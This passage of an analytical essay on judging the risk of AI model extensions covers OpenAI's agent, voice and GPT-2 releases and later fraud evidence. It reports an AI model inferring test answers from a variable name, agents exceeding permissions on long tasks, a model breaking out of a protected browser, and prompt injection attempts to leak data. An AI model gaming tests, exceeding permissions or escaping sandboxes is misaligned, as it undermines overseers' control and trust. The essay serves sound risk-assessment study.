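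OpenAI used the rule in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and work with a customer's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a new model in the same family as the earlier o3, so the agent was not a pure extension, but it largely combined tools that OpenAI had already released separately. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but for the first time it treated a launch as High in biology. NTI's *Risky Business* praised this as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

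Observers disagreed about whether the agent was more dangerous than earlier models. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, while Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* found that it appeared riskier on certain tests. The High rating does not settle this, because it compares the whole system with the tools available in 2021 rather than with o3.

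The biology rating also did not cover the dangers most closely tied to the new tools. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page for the agent to follow. OpenAI dealt with this separately, for example by making the agent ask before certain actions and by switching off its memory. In one test of the model without these protections, the agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, while an earlier browsing agent based on o3 resisted 75%.

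The rule led to a quicker answer for Astra's cyber capabilities. On 6 August 2026, within days of the relevant tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September its experts had seen Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later, with restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

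In biology the uncertainty has lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the precautionary reasoning used for ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI was still using it for Astra 14 months after the agent's launch. Experts need only days to test whether they can break into a browser, but a laboratory trial with novices takes months. A precautionary rating in biology may therefore become permanent because nobody finishes the study that could end it.

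OpenAI also did not clearly show that it had done what its framework requires after a Critical finding. The framework commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, and its announcement listed those controls without giving a standard that outsiders could check them against.

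### Extending a model that is already above a threshold

In late September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, work for long periods and contact people by email or text message. Dots were much more purely an extension of an existing capability than ChatGPT agent was. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings, High for biology and Critical for cyber, and focused on how the model and its safeguards behaved in the new product.

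Some of these tests compared Astra running as a dot with Astra running in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. Long-running work caused more problems. When testers gave a dot ten other tasks instead of five between its first and last, the share of cases in which it moderately exceeded its permissions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

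Testers also found ways to manipulate dots, some of which OpenAI had not fixed by launch. OpenAI judged the launch appropriate because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This may well have been the right decision, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether a rate of 30% or 40% would have stopped the launch.

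A limit also makes the precautionary rule usable for extensions. No test can prove that a new feature adds no risk, so a company that treated every possible increase as real would never launch one.

### What structure adds to expert judgement

| | Informal judgement | Structured analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Often weeks, but a precautionary rule lets a company act sooner |
| Consistency | Depends on who takes part | Better if the criteria stay the same |
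| Openness to challenge | Poor if nobody writes down the reasons | Good if the company publishes its reasons and limits |
| Unforeseen harms | Good if the experts look widely | Poor if staff check only the listed categories |
| False precision | Low, although experts can be overconfident | High if weak numbers decide the result |

The best-known evidence on consistency comes from psychology and medicine. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas or other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired or distracted expert may not.

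This result applies only partly to AI. Researchers can build a good formula for medical diagnosis because they know the outcomes of thousands of past patients. A formula may also work for telephone fraud or for predicting which spoken requests get past a filter, because a developer sees many cases of each. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so nobody can fit a formula for them or check whether it beats the experts.

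The lack of feedback is also a reason to distrust the experts, who rarely find out that they were wrong. In the laboratory trial described earlier, which did test their forecasts, the median forecast of novices' success with AI was five times too high. For rare disasters, the most useful lesson from Grove's work is therefore the modest one of deciding beforehand which facts matter and treating every case the same way.

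People still have to look for problems that the rules don't cover. OpenAI used to test whether a model could pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that only one would bind. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred this from a computer variable whose name included "single_true". A procedure that only compared scores with a threshold would have missed the flaw.

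Exact scores can also overstate a capability. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

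*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is the most relevant result for extensions. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks.

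Stelling and colleagues based these scores on what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether commitments existed rather than how good they were. They acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little. The study also predates Anthropic's and Google's 2026 revisions to their frameworks.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined the framework's wording to determine which actions it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

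*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The phrase doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be, so it could apply to a model of any ability. The commentary also doubts that the Safety Advisory Group or the board could stop a launch that the company's leaders wanted.

A framework can still influence a company without guaranteeing anything. Under the framework that Coggins and colleagues examined, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. But outsiders could not have used the framework to predict how long the delay would last, or to show that a shorter delay would have violated it.

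The companies have a serious case for flexibility. Google argues that it cannot always know in advance which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's. Anthropic found specific lists of future controls "overly rigid". Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about Anthropic's new policy, partly because it dropped the implied promise to pause if risks became unacceptable. They later grew more positive, and think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it will not follow.

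These are good reasons to stay flexible about tests and safeguards, which go out of date, but much weaker reasons to leave the acceptable level of risk undefined. A company can change its tests every month and still write down, before it sees the results, how large an increase in risk it would accept.

### A decision record that others can check

A company could make its judgement on an extension much easier to check by keeping a short record. Here is an invented example for the company that wants to add live speech to an unchanged text model.

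| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same text model without speech, and the tools available in 2021 |
| Routes to harm considered | Fake helpdesks, and callers who now play recorded messages |
| Routes set aside | Imitating a relative, because the product has only preset voices |
| Tests run | The same 400 harmful requests, typed and spoken; 50 one-hour conversations |
| Tests not run | Callers with poor phone lines, because of time |
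| Largest acceptable increase | Harmful requests that succeed may rise by 2 percentage points, and the whole 95% interval must lie below this |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted a daily limit on calls; the chief executive declined because clinics make many calls |
| Conditions for reopening | A new language, bulk access for call centres, or 20 confirmed fraud accounts in a month |

The record should show the date of each entry, so readers can see whether the company chose its limit before or after the tests. Under this example's limit, the company could not launch if refusals fell by 3 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 5.2), as in the paired test described earlier. It would have to improve the safeguards or openly change the limit.

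The record should include tests that nobody ran, because otherwise a reader can't tell a danger that testers ruled out from one they never examined. In this example, a critic could point out that fraudsters often use bad phone lines and noise may weaken a model's refusals.

Recording dissent is useful even when the majority is right. If fraud later increases through accounts that make thousands of calls a day, the company will know that one reviewer expected this and what remedy they proposed. Anthropic already sends internal criticism of a draft Risk Report to the people who approve it, and afterwards to its board and trust. Reviewers may speak less freely if they expect publication, so a public version could include the objection without the reviewer's name.

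Publishing some entries would help criminals. A fraudster who knew exactly how many confirmed accounts would trigger a review could try to stay below that number. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports are a workable compromise. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the public version discloses where the company has removed something. For live speech, the company could publish that a rise in confirmed fraud would reopen the decision, and give the exact number only to its staff and outside reviewers.

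## Checking a past judgement against later misuse

A decision record lets a reviewer check, a year or two after a launch, whether the company's judgement was right. Most past decisions left no such record, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the prediction from a system card or an announcement. They need to know which harm the prediction covered, over what period, against which baseline and with which safeguards. For example, OpenAI's 2024 judgement on GPT-4o's voice concerned a product with preset voices, so misuse of a later version that could copy anyone's voice would not show that the judgement was wrong.

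Vaguely worded judgements are harder to check. OpenAI concluded that voice did not "meaningfully" increase the risk, and a critic and a defender could read the same fraud figures and each claim to be right. Before looking at any evidence of misuse, the scorer should choose a reading that the company would have accepted at the time.

Harm after a launch does not by itself prove the judgement wrong. Suppose a company gives each of 20 extensions a 5% chance of causing noticeable misuse. If those estimates are correct and the cases are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one extension will cause such misuse. Four or more would be much stronger evidence that the estimates were too low, because that would happen less than 2% of the time under the same assumptions. A long track record is therefore more informative than a single failure, but companies seldom publish the probabilities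 needed to build one.

The scorer also has to estimate what would have happened without the extension. In an invented example, reported telephone fraud rises by 30% in countries where a company has launched live speech, and by 25% in similar countries where it has not. The best estimate of the feature's effect is then 5 percentage points, not 30. This assumes that fraud would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups. Callers with the feature can also defraud people in countries without it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

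### Where evidence of misuse comes from

Developers' threat reports come closest to linking misuse with a particular model, because investigators can see what the culprits asked it to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report can show that a kind of misuse happened but not how common it is. For influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion, the company cannot itself see what happens after the operation goes live.

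The report also estimates uplift, meaning how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. These estimates are investigators' judgements, because nobody can observe the same gang carry out the same operation without AI.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample shows more of the variety among offenders, but it includes only those whom Anthropic's filters and investigators caught.

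Google can look for AI misuse beyond its own users. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Investigators looking into a break-in may find signs of AI whichever company made it, though they may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. A newer edition also covers both Gemini and other companies' tools.

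Incident databases cover many developers at once. One of them, the AI Incident Database, is a public collection built largely from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Such a database is useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody predicted, but it is a poor measure of how often common harms occur, because journalists may cover a new kind of scam when it first appears and stop once it becomes common.

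Police and consumer agencies count fraud victims and losses regardless of the tool used, but most victims never report the fraud. The economist Keith Anderson found in 2021 that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the United States, or about one in 21, had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Those who do complain often cannot tell whether a voice or message was AI-generated, let alone which company's model produced it.

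Child-protection hotlines receive reports from online platforms and the public, and their analysts can examine the reported material. Their totals depend heavily on how platforms report. Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms were allowed to start bundling related reports. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents.

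### How the evidence can mislead

A predicted harm may never appear because safeguards prevented it. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed a criminal had developed the attack with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented that. Someone who later counted victims might find none and conclude that there had been no danger. Scorers should therefore also count attempts, such as blocked requests and banned accounts. Many attempts with little harm would support a prediction that the safeguards would work, but not a prediction that the feature was harmless.

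Misuse may also come from a different tool with the same ability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that culprits may use several models at different points in their work. A fake video found online can confirm that video generation is dangerous, but it is evidence against a particular launch only if account logs, watermarks or other traces connect it to the launched tool.

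Detection and reporting tend to rise over time. Anthropic's first threat report discussed one commercial influence network, and its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations. Misuse may well have grown, but the number of users and the effort spent looking for offenders may have grown too. If 1,000 cases occur every year and investigators go from finding 5% of them to 15%, recorded cases triple from 50 to 150. Surveys that ask a random sample of the public about fraud avoid much of this problem because they do not depend on who decides to complain.

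A company may judge the risk of severe harm correctly but not address a lesser harm that follows. If it rated a voice feature low risk for biological weapons, that rating could be entirely correct even if swindlers adopted the feature the next day. Marking the rating wrong would be unfair, but it would also be misleading to count the launch as a success. The scorer should therefore judge separately whether the company answered its question correctly and whether it asked the right question. Both verdicts are especially important for extensions into voice and images, because much of their documented misuse is fraud and sexual abuse.

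### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is an unusually well-documented case of a risk judgement that can be checked against later misuse. GPT-2 was a new model rather than an extension, but OpenAI released it in four sizes and, before releasing each larger version, had to judge what it would add to those already public.

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It released a 355-million version in May and a 774-million version in August. That August it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million version could change its plan to release the largest, which it published in November. The gaps between releases gave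 OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits, according to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

OpenAI sorted potential misusers into people with little skill, people able to build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state hackers. It then monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse, but the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and interest had faded by May. When it released the largest version, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but said it could not be aware of every threat.

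How reassuring such a finding is depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch misuse. If *p* is the chance, before anyone looks, that misuse is happening, and *d* is the chance that monitoring would detect it, then after finding nothing

*chance of misuse = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)*

If the initial chance of misuse is 30%, finding none lowers it to about 4% when monitoring catches misuse 90% of the time, but only to about 26% when monitoring catches it 20% of the time.

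OpenAI's monitoring was probably fairly weak. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, so OpenAI had no account logs to examine, and it could learn little about state hackers from the forums. GPT-2's text was also hard to recognise. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's output, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. If the detector also mislabelled 5% of human writing, and one post in 100 came from GPT-2, about 84% of its alarms would be false.

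The timing weakens the finding further. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse on the day it released the largest version, so it could only have been watching the smaller ones, and the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months. Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, which partly filled this gap in the evidence. Nobody reported serious misuse of the copy either, but its release limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting.

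Partners' tests gave more direct evidence about what the model could do. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the largest version. That increase was a fair measure of what the final release added, but the total increase from the 355-million-parameter version, the smallest of the three, was 0.84 points. A developer that looked only at the last step could miss most of the change.

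Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's caution was excessive from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction, including complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. When the 774-million-parameter version came out in August, MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

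The absence of observed misuse doesn't prove these critics right. GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to be useful to criminals, the delay may have put them off, or they may have used it without being detected. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. The best defence of OpenAI's caution is that it delayed researchers' access to the larger versions by nine months at most, and a small chance of preventing serious harm could justify that delay. This defence depends on what OpenAI knew at the time, so it would hold even if nobody ever misused the model.

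It also depends on each release stage lasting as long as planned. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later. That left almost no time to learn from the hosted stage before the model was publicly available.

### What later influence operations add

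Since then, people have done all four things that OpenAI feared, using much stronger models. Anthropic's September 2026 report alone contains an example of each.

| Feared in 2019 | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Misleading news | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for a network of some 70 fake news sites |
| Impersonation | A copy of a real activist's account, which operators used to talk to his contacts inside Iran |
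| Fake social media posts | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, in a campaign aimed mainly at Malaysia |
| Spam and phishing | A suspected Russian espionage group that automated much of its phishing |

The political campaigns may not have achieved much. Investigators often rate how far an operation spreads on the Breakout Scale, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) scored above 2, the rating for operations that appear on several platforms but do not reach real audiences. In 2026 Anthropic also rated the fake news sites and the Malaysian campaign 2. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, similarly found that some operations relied on mass-produced, low-quality content and got minimal engagement.

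These results suggest that writing was seldom the limiting step. A propagandist who can produce thousands of articles still has to get people to read them. In Anthropic's cases, the widest reach came through state media that already had an audience, and Anthropic gave a rating of 4 to one operation that supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic. Low scores are only partial evidence that an operation was weak, though, because developers sometimes shut operations down before they can find an audience.

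High scores need as much care. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian operation in Latin America its first 5, but that score measures the reach of the whole operation rather than the part that AI added. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did use it for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But much of what its front organisation published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they worked for.

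An operation that OpenAI exposed two months earlier shows the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed expert institute for which ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Copying, an older method, served in place of AI-written articles, and without ChatGPT the operators might have written the posts themselves.

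Even wide reach would not prove that a campaign changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

The fear about phishing has stronger support, perhaps because a phishing email needs only one reader. The espionage group in Anthropic's report took email records from at least eight organisations. This evidence fits OpenAI's prediction in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text grew more reliable. It doesn't support the broader claim that GPT-2 itself was dangerous that year, since GPT-2's text was far less coherent than later models' text. Companies have also become much better at spotting misuse since then, so the rise in known cases is not a reliable measure of how much misuse has increased.

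## Voice and real-time conversation

In August 2024, OpenAI judged that giving GPT-4o a voice added no meaningful risk. It relied mainly on outsiders' attempts to misuse the model, written tests converted to speech, and a study of whether the voice could change people's political views.

### The evidence OpenAI had in 2024

More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to misuse GPT-4o between March and June 2024. Ten of them began with single spoken exchanges on an unfinished version. Testers used the iPhone app and talked to the model in real time, as customers would, only in the last of four phases, which involved 65 testers.

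This work found risks that text models do not have. OpenAI found that GPT-4o occasionally copied the user's own voice without being asked. In one recording it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. The preset voices and the voice detector therefore had to prevent accidental imitation as well as deliberate impersonation. An audio model may also recognise who is speaking, so OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. Correct refusals rose from 83% of test cases in an early version to 98% at launch.

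OpenAI published two sets of scores for the converted tests. Speech scored slightly lower than text on safety in the main part of the PDF (0.93 against 0.95), but slightly higher in its appendix and in the web version (1.0 against 0.99). Both gaps are small, so the claim that refusals carried over is reasonable for clear synthetic speech, which is all these tests used.

For the persuasion study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation, with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured how far their party preferences had shifted afterward and again a week later.

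| Format | GPT-4o, immediately | Human, immediately | GPT-4o, a week later | Human, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | −0.72% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 0.82% | 1.78% |

GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the human effect, and its conversations had 65%. Most of the effect had disappeared a week later, regardless of who was speaking. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips is small and may well be due to chance.

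OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text, using thresholds it had set in advance. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI's scoring rule also made it hard for voice to change GPT-4o's overall rating. Under the 2023 framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. Text had already put GPT-4o at Medium, so voice could have raised that rating only by reaching High in some category.

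### When text results can stand in for speech

The persuasion study compared GPT-4o's voice with a human voice rather than with GPT-4o's own writing, so it does not show what the voice added. OpenAI also measured opinions on topics such as abortion and immigration for text, but party preference for voice. The lower rating for voice therefore does not show that GPT-4o is less persuasive when it speaks. Some testers suspected the opposite, and worried that false claims would be more convincing if the model delivered them with emotion.

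An automated voice that is 65% as persuasive as a person's can also have a larger total effect if it is cheap enough. Suppose a campaign pays human callers $15 an hour and could run an automated voice for $3 an hour (both numbers are invented). The same budget would buy five times as many conversations and, at 65% of the effect each, about 3.25 times the total shift in opinion. This assumes that people are as willing to talk to a machine as to a person. Most of the shift might still disappear within a week.

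OpenAI tested only one of the four risk categories, persuasion, in audio. It based its ratings for cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour on text tests.

That shortcut is sensible when the danger comes from information that a user could get from the same model in writing, such as code for an attack. In text, GPT-4o solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 attempts at tasks that required it to copy itself and keep running independently. Adding a voice seems unlikely to have made such weak abilities severely dangerous.

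For the same reason, the anecdotal evidence about noise and interruptions matters less for severe harm. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk in biology after testing a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. If background noise made the released model answer a question it should have refused, the caller would get information that OpenAI had already judged not very dangerous. The same failure would be much more serious in a model rated High.

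Text results can't stand in for speech tests when the harm depends on the sound of a voice or on live conversation. A written test can't show whether a model will copy a voice or recognise a speaker. Even GPT-4o's cyber rating was incomplete, because OpenAI's hacking challenges covered only attacks on software. A hacker can also phone a company's helpdesk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a new password. GPT-4o's low scores didn't show how much its voice would help with such a call.

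### The more cautious decision on Voice Engine

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published just over four months before the GPT-4o card, introduced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and already used it to produce ChatGPT's preset voices. But it let only a small group of partners create new voices, citing the potential for misuse in an election year.

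The partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI thought any wide release should also include a check that the speaker had knowingly taken part, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.

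OpenAI launched GPT-4o with preset voices and withheld Voice Engine in the same year, and both decisions follow from the same threat model. A scammer impersonating a victim's grandson needs a voice close to the grandson's, which Voice Engine could supply and GPT-4o's preset voices could not. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explicitly links the preset voices to the company's caution over Voice Engine.

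OpenAI made the Voice Engine decision through something closer to informal judgement, and its announcement gave no test scores or thresholds. OpenAI did, however, directly consider impersonation, the most obvious criminal use of a synthetic voice. The structured assessment of GPT-4o used thresholds and a large study, but its four ratings did not cover impersonation, which OpenAI handled separately.

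OpenAI has since relaxed its position. As of October 2026, it lets eligible business customers copy a voice if the speaker records a set consent phrase and that recording matches the voice sample. Any customer of its developer service can also create a voice from a written description, with no recording or consent. OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person or a child. A rough likeness made from a description might still be enough to fool a frightened relative on a poor phone line, even though it is not a copy of anyone's voice.

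Other general AI companies now offer voice cloning. xAI, for example, lets developers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes and use it in live conversation. Products like this have blurred the distinction between general assistants and specialised cloning tools, which was fairly clear in 2024.

### Fraud and impersonation since the launch

Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, reports that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era when OpenAI replaced it in July 2026. The 2024 judgement therefore applied until then, and fraud figures for 2025 fall within that period.

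The FBI gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Older adults lost $352 million of this, according to AARP. Voice cloning accounts for only part of the total.

| Type of fraud | Losses reported in 2025 | Role of voice |
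|---|---|---|
| Distress scams | More than $5 million | The caller imitates a relative in trouble |
| Fake business payments involving AI | More than $30 million | Sometimes a follow-up call in an executive's voice |
| Job fraud involving AI | About $13 million | Applicants disguise their voices and faces |
| Romance scams involving AI | $19 million | Mostly written profiles and scripts |
| Investment fraud involving AI | $632 million | Fake celebrity recordings, and written chats with many victims at once |
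| Government impersonation by any method | $798 million | Often a phone call, but no copied voice is needed |

The $5 million figure for distress scams is surprisingly small for such a well-known danger, and it is certainly too low. If only one victim in 21 complained, as Anderson found for mass-market fraud, the true loss would be about $105 million, assuming that victims who don't complain lose as much on average as those who do. They may well lose less. The FBI had not published such a breakdown before, so the figures also can't be used to tell whether losses rose after GPT-4o's launch.

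The total for all scams is even less certain. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported losses at a record $15.9 billion, while estimates run to more than $500 billion a year.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 32,424 complaints about people posing as government staff, up from 17,367 in 2024, and losses almost doubled from $406 million. This fraud matters for judging GPT-4o because the preset voices offer no protection against it. Few people know what a particular tax official sounds like, so an impersonator can use any confident voice.

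But the FBI's figures cover every method of contact, including email and human callers, and at least some of the largest operations still use call centres. In December 2025 Indian police raided one in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 Americans. The FBI linked the network to more than $48.7 million in losses. Losses to fake technical support, another crime that relies heavily on the phone, rose by 46% in 2025, about half as fast as losses to fake officials. If cheap automated calls were the main cause, one might expect both to rise at a similar rate. The increase in impersonation is a reason to look for AI callers, but it is not evidence that AI callers caused the increase.

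These figures don't show which software criminals used, though individual cases sometimes do. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used software from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic voices. The call came months before GPT-4o existed, so voice cloning was already part of the baseline when OpenAI made its judgement.

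For general assistants, the clearest evidence comes from experiments. The automated callers in the 2024 scam study mentioned earlier used GPT-4o's real-time voice and had no real victims. The study showed that a general assistant could carry out the steps of a phone scam within months of OpenAI's judgement, but it did not measure how often people used one for scams.

OpenAI's assessment holds up fairly well, but its choice of what to test looks worse. The fraud figures do not contradict a low rating for weapons, hacking software or autonomy, and the restriction on copied voices dealt with the danger that has since produced distress scams. However, OpenAI tested whether a voice could change someone's vote, while the documented harm from synthetic voices has mostly involved money.

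### Newer real-time models

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced its old voice mode with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports new tests based on recordings from users who agreed to share them. On requests involving illicit behaviour, the old voice mode responded acceptably in 74% of cases and GPT-Live-1 in 97%. In a second set of tests, using invented requests read by a synthetic voice, the old mode scored 63% and GPT-Live-1 again scored 97%.

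Those scores are far below the perfect scores that GPT-4o's audio received for illicit requests in 2024, but the two sets are not comparable because OpenAI built the new tests around the old voice mode's weak points. This lowers the old model's score and makes its replacement look better by comparison. The failure rate among ordinary users was probably much lower than 26%. The results still show that real conversations contained failures the converted 2024 tests had missed.

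The new tests may also have a gap, because OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings before generating the model's responses. If the model worked from the transcript, the tests left out the noise and interruptions that had worried testers two years earlier. Separate testers did try distorted audio, along with scams and impersonation, and OpenAI reports that its fixes for the problems they found still worked in later rounds of testing.

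OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, which removed the only category it had tested in audio in 2024. The remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-Live, working alone, could not plausibly reach High in any of them. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5, a text model it had already released. This is a good use of text results, since a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one at the same task.

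The harder problem is that GPT-Live can pass difficult requests to OpenAI's strongest models. In 2024, a failed refusal could expose only what GPT-4o knew, but with GPT-Live it might expose the knowledge of a model that OpenAI rates High. OpenAI says the stronger model's safeguards still apply to any work it receives. OpenAI has also added monitors that can interrupt a suspicious conversation or end the call.

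That answer became weaker two months later. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) opened the model to outside developers, added support for phone calls, and set the price of voice at $0.05 a minute. That is $3 an hour, plus the cost of whatever model does the reasoning. Developers can use Astra for the reasoning or choose another company's model, in which case that work no longer inherits OpenAI's safeguards. The announcement does not mention a new risk assessment, although phone access and a free choice of model both change the conditions that the July card described.

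OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), published at the launch of an earlier voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, described automated classifiers that can stop harmful conversations on its developer services. Developers must also tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Scammers will ignore the disclosure rule, so the classifiers matter more. Fraud is hard to detect, however, because a fake bank helpdesk and a real one may use almost the same words until the caller asks for money.

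Misuse may at least become easier to trace. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a hidden watermark since 31 July 2026, and anyone can check for it with a public tool. A victim cannot use the tool during a call, but an investigator with a good recording might be able to tell whether the voice came from OpenAI. With enough recordings, a reviewer could later begin to separate harm done with OpenAI's voices from harm done with other tools.

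### Emotional reliance

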